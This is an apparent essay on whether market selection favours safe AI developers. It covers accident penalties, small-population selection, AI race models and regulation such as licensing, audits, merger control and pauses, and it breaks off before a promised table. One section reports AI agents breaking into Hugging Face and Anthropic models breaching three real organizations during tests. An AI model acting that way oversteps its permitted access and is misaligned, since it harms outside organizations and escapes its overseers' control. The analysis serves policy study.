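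Firms that break environmental law seem to lose little market value beyond their legal and clean-up costs. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that the fall in firms' value was similar to the fines, damages and clean-up costs they had to pay, which leaves almost nothing for lost reputation. Mirova's publication of the same title gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148, so the comparison covers fewer than a third of the cases. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) still reproduced the result, then repeated the study on newer violations. Share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant.

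The most likely reason is that pollution mostly harms neighbours, who are rarely the firm's customers. Customers who buy solvent get the same product even if the factory has poisoned a river.

### What does carelessness save?

Whether these losses deter anyone depends on how likely an accident is. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite official figures that 8% of US petrochemical sites reported an accident between 1994 and 2000, or a little over 1% a year. Even if every accident cost shareholders the average $306 million, the expected loss would be under $4 million a year per site. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth less than $2 million a year to shareholders. If the full cost to society were ten times as high, the precaution would be worth up to $18 million a year to society, but a company that considered only its shareholders would not spend even $3 million a year on it. Capelle-Blancard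 and Laguna questioned whether the expected loss was a serious threat to managers.

Savage describes the same choice for an airline. If S is the probability that a flight does not crash, the airline's expected safety cost per flight is

e(S) + (1 − S)D

where e(S) is what it spends on prevention and D is what a crash would cost it. The cost is lowest when the price of a little more safety equals the reduction in expected crash costs. An airline that only wanted to minimise costs would stop there. It would go further only if passengers paid more to fly with a safer airline.

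Passengers can't easily drive unsafe airlines out of business, because they can't tell which airlines are safer. Crashes are rare, and many result from such unusual chains of events that it is hard to judge the airline by them. Data on engine shutdowns and pilot errors are hard to get and interpret. Savage adds that airlines think it unseemly to advertise a better crash record, and that such advertising might scare people away from flying. Complaints about service are a poor guide to safety. They were not correlated with safety incidents at nine large US airlines in the 1990s, although they were at 21 regional airlines.

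An airline could therefore cut its spending on safety, charge the usual fare and keep the difference until it had a fatal accident, which could take a long time. In the early 1980s, an airline with 200,000 flights a year could expect a fatal accident about once in 13 years. If it doubled its risk, it would still have a 47% chance of going five years without one, down from 69%. An airline close to bankruptcy has even less reason to be careful, because it can save money now and leave its creditors with the cost of a later crash. Banks with little capital and a worthless charter have the same incentive.

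Savage doubts that this leads to a race to the bottom. Passengers can recognise a notorious airline even if they can't rank the others, and some airlines with very bad records have had to shrink or close. So the market may remove the worst airlines without rewarding the safest ones.

### Injured workers in Oregon

Share prices don't show which firms survive. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), by Mark Pagell and six co-authors, examines survival directly, using records of more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, most of the team had expected safe employers to last longer because they would attract and keep better staff.

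Pagell and colleagues counted an organization as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. Their measure of safety was disabling claims, which cover injuries that keep a worker off the job for at least three days or are likely to cause permanent disability. These injuries are harder for employers to hide than minor ones.

Organizations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The effect was strongest among large, old organizations, which could best afford to prevent injuries. Having claims made organizations with more than 100 employees more likely to survive until the claims exceeded about $9 million a quarter, a level almost none would ever reach, so a large manufacturer can treat a serious injury as a running cost. Organizations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High costs were more likely to harm small, young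 or fast-growing organizations, and a serious injury can probably ruin a small builder.

One obvious reason to doubt this result is that a firm that lasts longer has more time for someone to get hurt. Suppose every firm has a 10% yearly risk of closing and a 10% yearly risk of a first claim, and that claims have no effect on closure. Firms that had a claim would last 15 years on average, and firms that never had one would last only five. With any constant risks, the first group would last more than twice as long on average, provided the record follows every firm until it closes.

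Comparing mortality rates avoids this problem, as long as a firm counts as having had a claim only from the date of the claim. Pagell and colleagues probably did something like this, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The reference list of *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* includes a standard guide to such methods, and a crude comparison of firms that ever had a claim with firms that never did would probably have shown a gap larger than 56%.

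Employer size raises a similar problem. An employer with 1,000 staff is almost certain to have a claim sooner or later, and large employers tend to survive. Pagell and colleagues compared organizations of similar size and controlled for growth, staff turnover, output per worker, industry and calendar time, using proxies for some of these. But their "more than 100 employees" category still covers firms of very different sizes.

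Firms heading for closure may also have fewer injuries because they have less work, and this explanation is harder to rule out. If two factories each have 200 workers, but one runs night shifts to meet its orders while the other has lost half its customers and its staff are often idle, the busy factory will probably have more injuries and outlast the other. Controls for growth and output per worker capture some of this difference, but only to the extent that they reflect how many hours people spent doing dangerous work.

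The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the market in Oregon drove out employers who hurt their workers, since even a generous correction for these problems is unlikely to turn a large survival advantage into a large penalty. It is weaker evidence that hurting workers helps a firm survive, and Pagell and colleagues could not identify a mechanism. Rosbach's *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* goes too far in reporting that the data refute the claim that better safety raises profits, because the study's outcome was survival, not profit.

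### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluation organization METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

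OpenAI's commercial results show no obvious penalty. In mid-August, The Business Times reported that its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At the end of September, Axios put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. A 75% rise in under seven weeks is so steep that the two reports may not measure the same thing. Bloomberg reported in the same week that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. There is less evidence for Anthropic. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, but customers had not yet had time to react to the disclosure.

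Unlike an event study, this comparison does not estimate how fast OpenAI would have grown without the break-in, and a company's revenue can grow quickly even as it loses many customers. OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, which would have attracted business whatever people thought of the incident. Its pauses in training also set it back, but revenue figures would not reflect that until later.

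A proper event study would be impossible for OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares that summer. Google and Meta do, but AI models account for only part of their value, so a loss of several billion dollars could be hidden by ordinary movements in the share price. Investors can react to AI news, as they did to DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025, but that news was about competition rather than an accident.

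### When markets select for safety

Customers have the strongest reason to leave a dangerous firm when it endangers them. This helps explain why airlines lose some traffic after a crash while polluters lose little beyond their legal costs. The victims of the 2026 break-ins were not buying the models that attacked them, and some buyers may have taken the incidents as a sign of how capable the models were. Liability law can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, and the environmental studies suggest that its shareholders then lose about as much as it pays.

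Customers and investors also need to know who caused the harm. Before an investigation ends, they can punish the wrong firms, and engine makers have suffered losses after crashes they had no part in. The Hugging Face attack was comparatively easy to trace because OpenAI had records of what its agents did. An attack by someone who had downloaded and altered an open-weight model would be much harder to trace.

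Finally, customers need a competitor to switch to. Before 1978 many American air routes had only one or two airlines, which may be why Borenstein and Zimmerman found hardly any loss of traffic after crashes in those years. Governments can also keep a damaged firm in business. Malaysia's government nationalised Malaysia Airlines after the airline lost two planes in 2014, one of them shot down over Ukraine. Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, but one who left OpenAI for Anthropic over the break-in would have learned within weeks that Anthropic's models had done something similar.

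Some AI failures meet all three conditions. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer knows at once which product did it and can try a rival the next day, so a developer whose assistant often does this will probably lose business. But if a model helps someone attack a hospital, the people harmed never chose the model, and investigators may never find out which model was used.

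## Can selection work on a handful of firms?

Selection can work on a handful of firms, but luck often matters more, and outsiders might need many decades of data to tell the two apart. A few firms that watch each other also compete differently from hundreds that don't. Some large AI developers do not depend on their AI business to survive, so the firm may be the wrong unit to count.

### Luck in small populations

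Biologists use the Moran process, a model from 1958, to work out how often a trait spreads through a small population by luck. Applied to firms, it starts with a fixed number of them, N, each following either an old practice or a new one. At each step, the model picks one firm to copy and another at random for the copy to replace. (It can pick the same firm twice, in which case nothing changes.) A firm with the new practice is r times as likely to be the one copied, so an r of 1.1 means a 10% advantage. Eventually every firm has the same practice. If the new practice starts in one firm, its chance of taking over is

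ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

When the practice makes no difference, r is 1 and the chance is simply 1/N.

| Effect of the new practice | Six firms | 600 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% advantage | 21% | 9% |
| None | 17% | 0.17% |
| 10% disadvantage | 13% | Practically zero |

Among six firms, a useful practice takes over only slightly more often than a useless one, and a harmful one still takes over about one time in eight. Among 600 firms, the useful practice is more than 50 times as likely to take over as the useless one. Its chance is only 9% because it starts in one firm out of 600. If it started in 100 of them, the same share as one in six, it would take over more than 99.9% of the time.

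The advantage of being safe may be much smaller than 10%. The chemical companies in the last section lost 1.3% of their value on average after an explosion. If safety made a firm 1.3% more likely to be copied, the practice would spread from one firm to all six 17.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% by luck alone. Selection among a few firms works much better when the advantage is large. A practice that doubled a firm's chance of being copied would spread to all six about half the time.

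Real firms differ from the model in ways that can strengthen or weaken selection. Managers usually copy firms that seem successful, which strengthens selection if the copied practice caused the success, but they may also copy habits that had nothing to do with it. The model treats all firms as equal in size, whereas a practice at a firm with half the market affects far more customers than the same practice at a small rival. New firms can bring in new practices, so no practice has to stay dominant permanently.

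When a practice spreads to all six firms by luck alone, it takes 30 steps on average. Those steps could take 30 years if firms changed only by replacing one another, or a few months if they often copied each other's methods.

### Seven firms and no closures

Suppose a researcher follows seven developers for four years and none of them closes. The industry's closure rate could still be high. If each firm faced a steady risk of 10.7% a year, the chance of seeing no closures in those 28 firm-years would be e^(−0.107 × 28), or 5%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 11% a year. That range includes the rate at which American tire makers left their industry before their shakeout, about 8% a year.

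The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the firms as independent. Most developers rely on the same few chip makers, so one shock could close several developers at once. The researcher must also choose the seven firms at the start of the period, because a sample of today's leading developers would include only survivors.

Comparing careful firms with careless ones is even harder. Suppose four of the seven are careless, but carelessness has no effect on survival. The first firm to close would still be a careless one 57% of the time. The first two would both be careless 29% of the time, and the first three 11%. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only if all four careless firms closed before any careful one, which would happen by chance 3% of the time, and by then more than half of the population would be gone.

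A study usually needs about 65 closures to have an 80% chance of detecting that careless firms close twice as often as careful ones. If seven developers each had a 5% chance of closing in a given year, and a new one replaced each that closed, 65 closures would take nearly 190 years.

### Rivals that watch each other

Diffuse competition is a reasonable simplification for hundreds of breweries. It fits frontier AI developers less well, because when OpenAI releases a model, Anthropic and Google can test it the same day and decide how to respond.

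Size is a poor guide to how much competitive pressure a firm puts on others. Ecologists can measure a firm's competitive strength by how much it raises other firms' risk of failure, separately from its own risk. Haveman and David report a consensus that failure generally becomes less likely as organizations grow. If Barnett is also right that organizations become weaker competitors as they grow large, a large firm can survive for a long time without being very good at what it does. Google's or Meta's survival in AI would then be weak evidence that its practices work.

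Economists and political scientists often study rivalry among a few players with game theory, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. A less capable team can catch up by taking more risk, but this helps less when μ is large, because capability then matters more.

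The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows anyone's capability, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

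s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ at 2, e at 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e at 1.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
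| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Knowing everyone's capability usually adds danger because the leader cuts safety when it sees a close second, but it can reduce danger when enmity (e) is lower. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk of disaster is 42% when two teams know each other's capability and 56% when each knows only its own.

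In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the result of a race between two states. A state with performance k₁ beats one with k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when small leads were highly decisive. Otherwise, the benefit of rivals learning that they are far apart outweighed the harm of learning that they are close. The lead in AI has changed hands within weeks, which suggests that small leads are not very decisive. That could change if a leading model greatly sped up its own developer's research.

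The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once, whereas AI developers can change course every month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

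Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If the disaster risk from racing is constant, both firms earn more by slowing to the pace of safety research once that risk exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 10%, or 5% a year. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead, especially if it can keep a new model secret for some months and so build a larger lead before its rival responds.

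*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster. But faster news can also tempt firms that only partly trust each other to each wait until the other has stopped.

These models reach different conclusions about information mainly because they differ in what firms can do with it. Knowing that a rival is close gives firms a reason to cut safety when they choose only once, but when they can respond to each other, it also lets them reward restraint.

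The same distinction probably explains a disagreement about very large disasters. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not slow the race, because the disaster would harm both players whoever caused it and so cancels out of each one's decision. That reasoning makes sense if a rival will go ahead regardless, but it is less convincing if the rival would also stop.

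More firms make mutual restraint harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated a catastrophe risk of 53% with two competing AI laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, risk rises because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and every extra rival gives it more business to win. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

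*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may enter too slowly, because each hopes to learn from the risks that others take first.

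All of these results depend on assumptions about what firms want and know. There is some evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

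Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. In later exploratory analysis of 338 players, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by 80–90%. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The experiment supports the idea that rivals copy each other's carelessness. But an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, and volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from a company's board.

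In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a trailing state does not always take more risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it avoids the risky technology until it has caught up.

Race models are awkward for ecologists because carelessness in these models comes from the situation, so all the firms can become careless without any of them closing. Replacing a careless developer with a careful one may do little good if the newcomer faces the same rivals.

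### What should researchers count?

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI rely on their parent companies' money, so whether such divisions survive depends on the parents' decisions as well as on competition in AI.

Researchers could instead study something that exists in larger numbers.

| Unit | How it spreads | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developers build new versions from old ones | One company decides the fate of many versions |
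| Training method | Developers copy or rediscover it | Methods change in use, and many stay secret |
| Safety practice | Developers imitate rivals or follow a shared standard | Engineers may not follow the written policy |
| Staff | People change jobs and train others | A newcomer may adopt the new employer's habits |

Model versions are the easiest to count. The OECD reports that the number of active text-to-text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. But a company that replaces an old version with a better one is updating a product, so a study that treated each retirement as a death would mostly record companies' release schedules.

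Training methods are a better case of selection. Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread from OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 to DeepSeek's reasoning model by January 2025, without either company having to replace the other. A researcher counting companies would call this adaptation, while one counting methods would call it selection. Hannan and Freeman make this point in a footnote on levels of analysis.

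Safety practices come closest to what governments care about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well they work long term. If developers kept the measures that prevented harm and dropped the rest, selection would favor safety. If they instead chose measures that were cheap or pleased officials, useless ones could spread just as easily.

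A study of practices would need the dates on which each developer adopted and abandoned each practice. Ten developers and twenty practices would give 200 histories, but far fewer independent observations, because the same managers decide on all twenty practices at a company. Data on staff could help explain how practices spread between companies, as they did in Phillips's study of law firms. Companies would still matter because, unlike training methods, they can be fined by a government.

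### Is the population really so small?

Ecologists could reply that the population looks tiny only because observers leave out minor firms and early attempts. The OECD counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, although it calls the market highly oligopolistic. Carroll pointed out that Microsoft and Apple also began as small firms. In 1996 he thought a technological breakthrough could quickly change the positions of two electric car makers, Solectria, which built about 100 cars a year, and Suntera, which had hardly any resources.

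With 47 firms, luck matters much less. In the Moran process, a practice with a 10% disadvantage that starts at one firm would spread to all 47 only 0.08% of the time, compared with 13% for a population of six. But this assumes that any firm can copy or replace any other. A start-up with one small model is unlikely to replace Google, and Google may never look at the start-up's safety procedures. If the six largest developers mostly copy each other, the figure for six firms describes them better, however many smaller firms exist.

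The reply is more convincing about how firms reach the top, since much of the selection may have happened before the leaders became large. A list of companies that ran out of money trying to train a large model could show whether careful ones dropped out more often. It would reveal less about what the survivors do once they have billions of dollars and only a few rivals.

### Which uses of the theory survive

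Economists can split an industry's improvement into change inside firms and replacement of some firms by others. The method works for any number of firms because it is arithmetic, but it only describes what happened, and with so few firms one unusual decision can dominate the result.

Ideas about how individual firms behave, such as inertia and imprinting, also remain useful, because a researcher could test them on one developer. For example, internal records could help explain why a developer kept an old rule after its managers wanted to drop it. Such a case can support or weaken an explanation, but it can't establish how common the behavior is.

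A handful of firms is too few to reliably estimate founding and failure rates. Researchers can borrow rates from other industries, but the result then depends largely on the comparison they choose. Suppose a researcher gives the tire industry's record the weight of 40 firm-years and adds 28 firm-years in which no AI developer left the field. The combined estimate of the yearly exit rate is 4.7% if the researcher uses the 8% rate from before the tire shakeout, and 11.8% if they use the 20% rate from during it. The AI record is too short to show which comparison is right.

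The theory is weakest when used to predict that the safest of a few developers will prevail. In the Moran process, a practice that starts in one of six firms has an 80% chance of spreading to all six only if it makes a firm five times as likely to be copied as a firm without it. Nothing in the evidence on accidents suggests that customers or investors reward safety that strongly.

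## Which policies could change the population of AI developers?

Governments can change who enters an industry, who grows and who leaves, but the results have often surprised lawmakers. Most AI laws so far require large developers to publish or report more about what they do. Merger decisions and rescues would more directly affect which developers survive.

### Railroads in Massachusetts

Investors founded 318 railroads in Massachusetts between 1825 and 1922, and other companies bought 167 of them. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Timothy Dowd used this record to compare three kinds of policy.

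The first was public money. According to Dobbin's *Railroads* (1995), state governments supplied 40% of the capital for American railroads in the 1830s and 1840s. Massachusetts granted three railroad charters in the 1820s, 34 in the 1830s and 78 in the 1840s. Towns wanted the trade a railroad would bring and cared little whether the line made a profit. The promoters of one New York line collected promises of $5.7 million from fifty towns, then built a zigzag route that connected the towns but served no major city. Failures also rose, reaching 49 in Massachusetts in the 1840s, and many of those companies never raised enough money to open.

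Corruption ended most public funding of railroads by the early 1870s. Massachusetts and other states then stopped railroads from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. The rule protected isolated towns, but railroads had used the high fares there to pay for price wars elsewhere. In Massachusetts, 41 railroads failed between 1870 and 1875. State officials then encouraged railroads to fix prices together, and only ten failed between 1876 and 1880. The depression that began in 1873 probably explains some of the earlier failures, and many of the weakest lines had already failed by 1876.

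In 1897 the Supreme Court upheld federal laws against railroad cartels. Railroads could no longer agree on prices, but federal law did not begin to regulate mergers until 1914. Dowd and Dobbin, in *Origins of the myth of neo-liberalism*, found that the change almost ended the founding of new railroads and set off a wave of acquisitions. This made the industry more concentrated, even though the laws were meant to limit concentrated power.

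Investors helped decide what form railroad consolidation took. *The Market That Antitrust Built* (Dobbin and Dowd 2000) describes a contest between railroads that wanted to bankrupt their rivals and buy what was left, and bankers who owned shares in many railroads and preferred friendly mergers. The bankers threatened to withhold capital from railroads that tried to bankrupt their rivals. Purchases after 1897 followed the pattern the bankers recommended, but this is only indirect evidence that the threats worked.

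*How Policy Shapes Competition* (Dobbin and Dowd, 1997) concluded that public money and tolerance of cartels increased foundings, while antitrust law reduced them. The ecological variables had their expected effects only after the analysis controlled for policy, so a researcher who ignored policy would also have misjudged the density model.

Each policy came only once, in one state, and antitrust law came when Massachusetts already had a dense railway network. Every charter the state granted between 1900 and 1920 went to a company taking over a failed line, so foundings might have stopped even without antitrust law. But railway economics alone did not determine policy, because Britain legalised cartels while the United States was banning them.

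### Telephone companies

The US government took a different approach with AT&T, the dominant telephone company, which had thousands of independent rivals. It filed an antitrust suit in 1913, and AT&T settled through an exchange of letters known as the Kingsbury Commitment. According to *Monopolization In Telecom And Media Markets*, AT&T agreed not to buy competing telephone companies, to submit pending purchases for approval and to connect its network to the independents' local exchanges.

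State governments were meanwhile pushing the other way. Between 1910 and 1920, 31 states set up commissions to regulate telephone companies. The commissions generally favoured a single connected network under one firm, usually AT&T's Bell system, and moved local prices towards Bell's higher ones. The country ended up with a near-monopoly. Records of independent companies in 48 states from 1902 to 1942 show that legal limits changed how telephone companies competed, but often in unintended ways.

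In Pennsylvania, telephone companies tended to help each other survive if their equipment was compatible and they did different things. Companies with incompatible equipment competed. Requiring companies to connect their networks can therefore keep small firms alive while also reducing the competition that the largest one faces.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule that lets customers easily move their data and tools from one developer to another. Gahntz recommends this kind of interoperability, along with lower costs of switching between cloud providers, as useful in almost any future market. It would help small developers win customers, but it would also help large developers take customers from them.

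### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to require developers to get a licence before training a frontier model. The main rules apply to developers or models above a certain size.

| Rules | Who they cover | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test for serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
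| California | Developers above 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
| Illinois | Developers above 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information and undergo outside audits |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

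The EU has the strongest power over individual models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's revenue is running at $70 billion a year, it earns $1 million in under eight minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $2.1 billion.

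President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Permission to enter

Licensing mainly affects the founding rate. A licence required only above a compute threshold would instead affect existing companies trying to reach the frontier. The EU's notification duty also applies at this stage, but developers only have to tell the Commission about a model and don't need its approval. China requires a security assessment and an official filing before companies offer many generative AI services to the public, so it controls release more than training. American export licences for advanced chips come closer to controlling training, because they limit how quickly Chinese developers can grow.

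In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety rules. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models. Congress has not created either body.

A licence would resemble a bank charter, which reduces failures but can also keep out newcomers. The ValuJet crash shows that a check on entry does little if inspectors then lose track of a fast-growing firm. An agency would also need to keep raising the threshold for a licence, or the requirement would soon cover many developers far behind the leaders.

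Existing developers could shape the conditions to suit themselves. For example, requiring several years of safety records would exclude every new company, however careful. A better condition would test what a newcomer can do before its first large training run, such as protecting the model from theft and giving inspectors access.

### Duties that grow with size

Size thresholds exempt small developers from compliance costs and so should have little effect on founding. They matter most to medium-sized firms about to cross the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but about 0.03% for one earning $70 billion. A developer with a 10% profit margin would need another $200 million in revenue to cover that cost.

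Chakravorti argued in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that regulators trying to protect the public in 2023 had unintentionally raised the risk of consolidation. The example shows one way this could happen, but the effect is probably modest at the frontier. A company that spends billions on computing will not leave the industry over a $20 million cost. That cost matters more to a specialist whose model crosses the compute threshold.

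A government could also avoid a sudden jump in duties by phasing them in as a developer's revenue grows from, say, $200 million to $1 billion, or by paying for the first audit. It could base some duties on what a model can do.

New York also requires developers to register, which could help researchers as well as officials. Organizational ecologists lack a register of developers, and a public list with dates of entry and exit would be a start.

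### Audits

Audits mainly encourage adaptation, since a developer that fails one can fix the problem and carry on. They would affect mortality only if a developer with a bad result lost its customers, investors or permission to operate. Bank examiners, for example, often had figures that showed a bank was weak long before anyone closed it.

Illinois requires outside audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and California passed acts on AI auditors in 2026. The White House accord also provides for an outside auditor. These audits could help markets select for safety, because customers and investors can rarely judge a developer's safety. But this would require auditors to publish results that let people compare developers. Confirmation that a company followed its own safety plan is little evidence of safety if the plan is weak.

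The auditors of frontier developers are also a population, and it may be small. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. If only two or three firms could audit a frontier developer, regulators might hesitate to ban an auditor for poor work. A shortage of auditors could also delay new developers, giving auditors control over entry that no legislature had assigned them. Governments could reduce the risk by accrediting auditors early and paying for some of their training.

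### Merger control

Merger control limits the number of developers that disappear through acquisition. It may also reduce the number founded, because investors may be more willing to back a start-up they could later sell to a large company.

Merger control misses some of the ways AI developers have left the field. American companies must notify the government before large acquisitions, but generally not before hiring a start-up's staff and taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger it could review, though it then cleared the deal. The railroads shifted to mergers when the courts barred cartels, and strict merger control could similarly push AI companies towards hiring deals unless the rules cover those too.

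Partial ownership is another gap. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that regulators should make companies unwind such holdings. It cites a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report on deals in which developers give cloud companies equity in return for computing. On this argument, the deals tie promising developers to the firms they might otherwise displace.

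The proposal could strengthen competition if the developers found other investors. If they did not, they would lose a source of money and computing that has kept them independent. A regulator could lower that risk by letting a cloud company keep its shares while limiting its voting rights and its exclusive claims on the developer's business.

Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, considers the usual warnings about concentration in AI mostly wrong and objects to treating size itself as a threat. Someone who wants slower progress could agree that bigger firms speed it up and want to block mergers for that reason. In most race models, however, each extra rival tends to make developers less careful, so a merger between two leading developers might reduce competition and also make AI safer. Antitrust officials have no established way to weigh one effect against the other.

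### Rescue, guarantees and insurance

When a government rescues firms, usually those it considers too important to lose, fewer close. No standing scheme protects AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing chips, then withdrew the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed.

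Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but it is weaker if a fall in investment or a shortage of chips hits several at once. Lenders also may not believe a government that rules out a bailout in advance. Suppose a developer has borrowed $30 billion, and each year there is a 10% chance that it defaults and its lenders lose half their money. Lenders would want about five percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If they expected the government to rescue the company half the time, they would want only 2.5 points. That would save the developer $750 million a year and give it an advantage over smaller rivals, even without a legal guarantee.

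Public money can also support entry, as it did for railroads, but the Massachusetts record suggests that many of the extra firms would fail. Those failures might be acceptable if a government wanted to try many approaches, but less so if failed developers left dangerous models behind. Gahntz recommends attaching structural conditions to public spending on AI. One condition could be that developers plan how to close down safely.

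Insurance pools make firms share the cost of accidents. Under American nuclear law, each reactor operator must contribute if the damages from an accident at any reactor exceed that plant's insurance. This gives operators a reason to watch one another. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

An insurance pool for AI developers could not cover the worst accidents, and equal contributions would favour the largest developers. If every member owed $500 million after an accident, a small developer could go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake. Contributions based on each developer's risk would be fairer and would reward careful firms, but nobody yet has the accident data needed to set them reliably.

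### Would a slowdown favour the largest firms?

An agreed pause could affect every part of the population, and people disagree about whom it would help. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Altman agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

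The case for a joint slowdown is that it gives safety research and inspection more time without the penalty a developer would face for stopping alone. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics say it could consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

The effect of a pause depends largely on which developers have to stop. Suppose the leader scores 60 on a capability test, a follower scores 48, and each normally gains two points a month. The table shows their scores after nine months.

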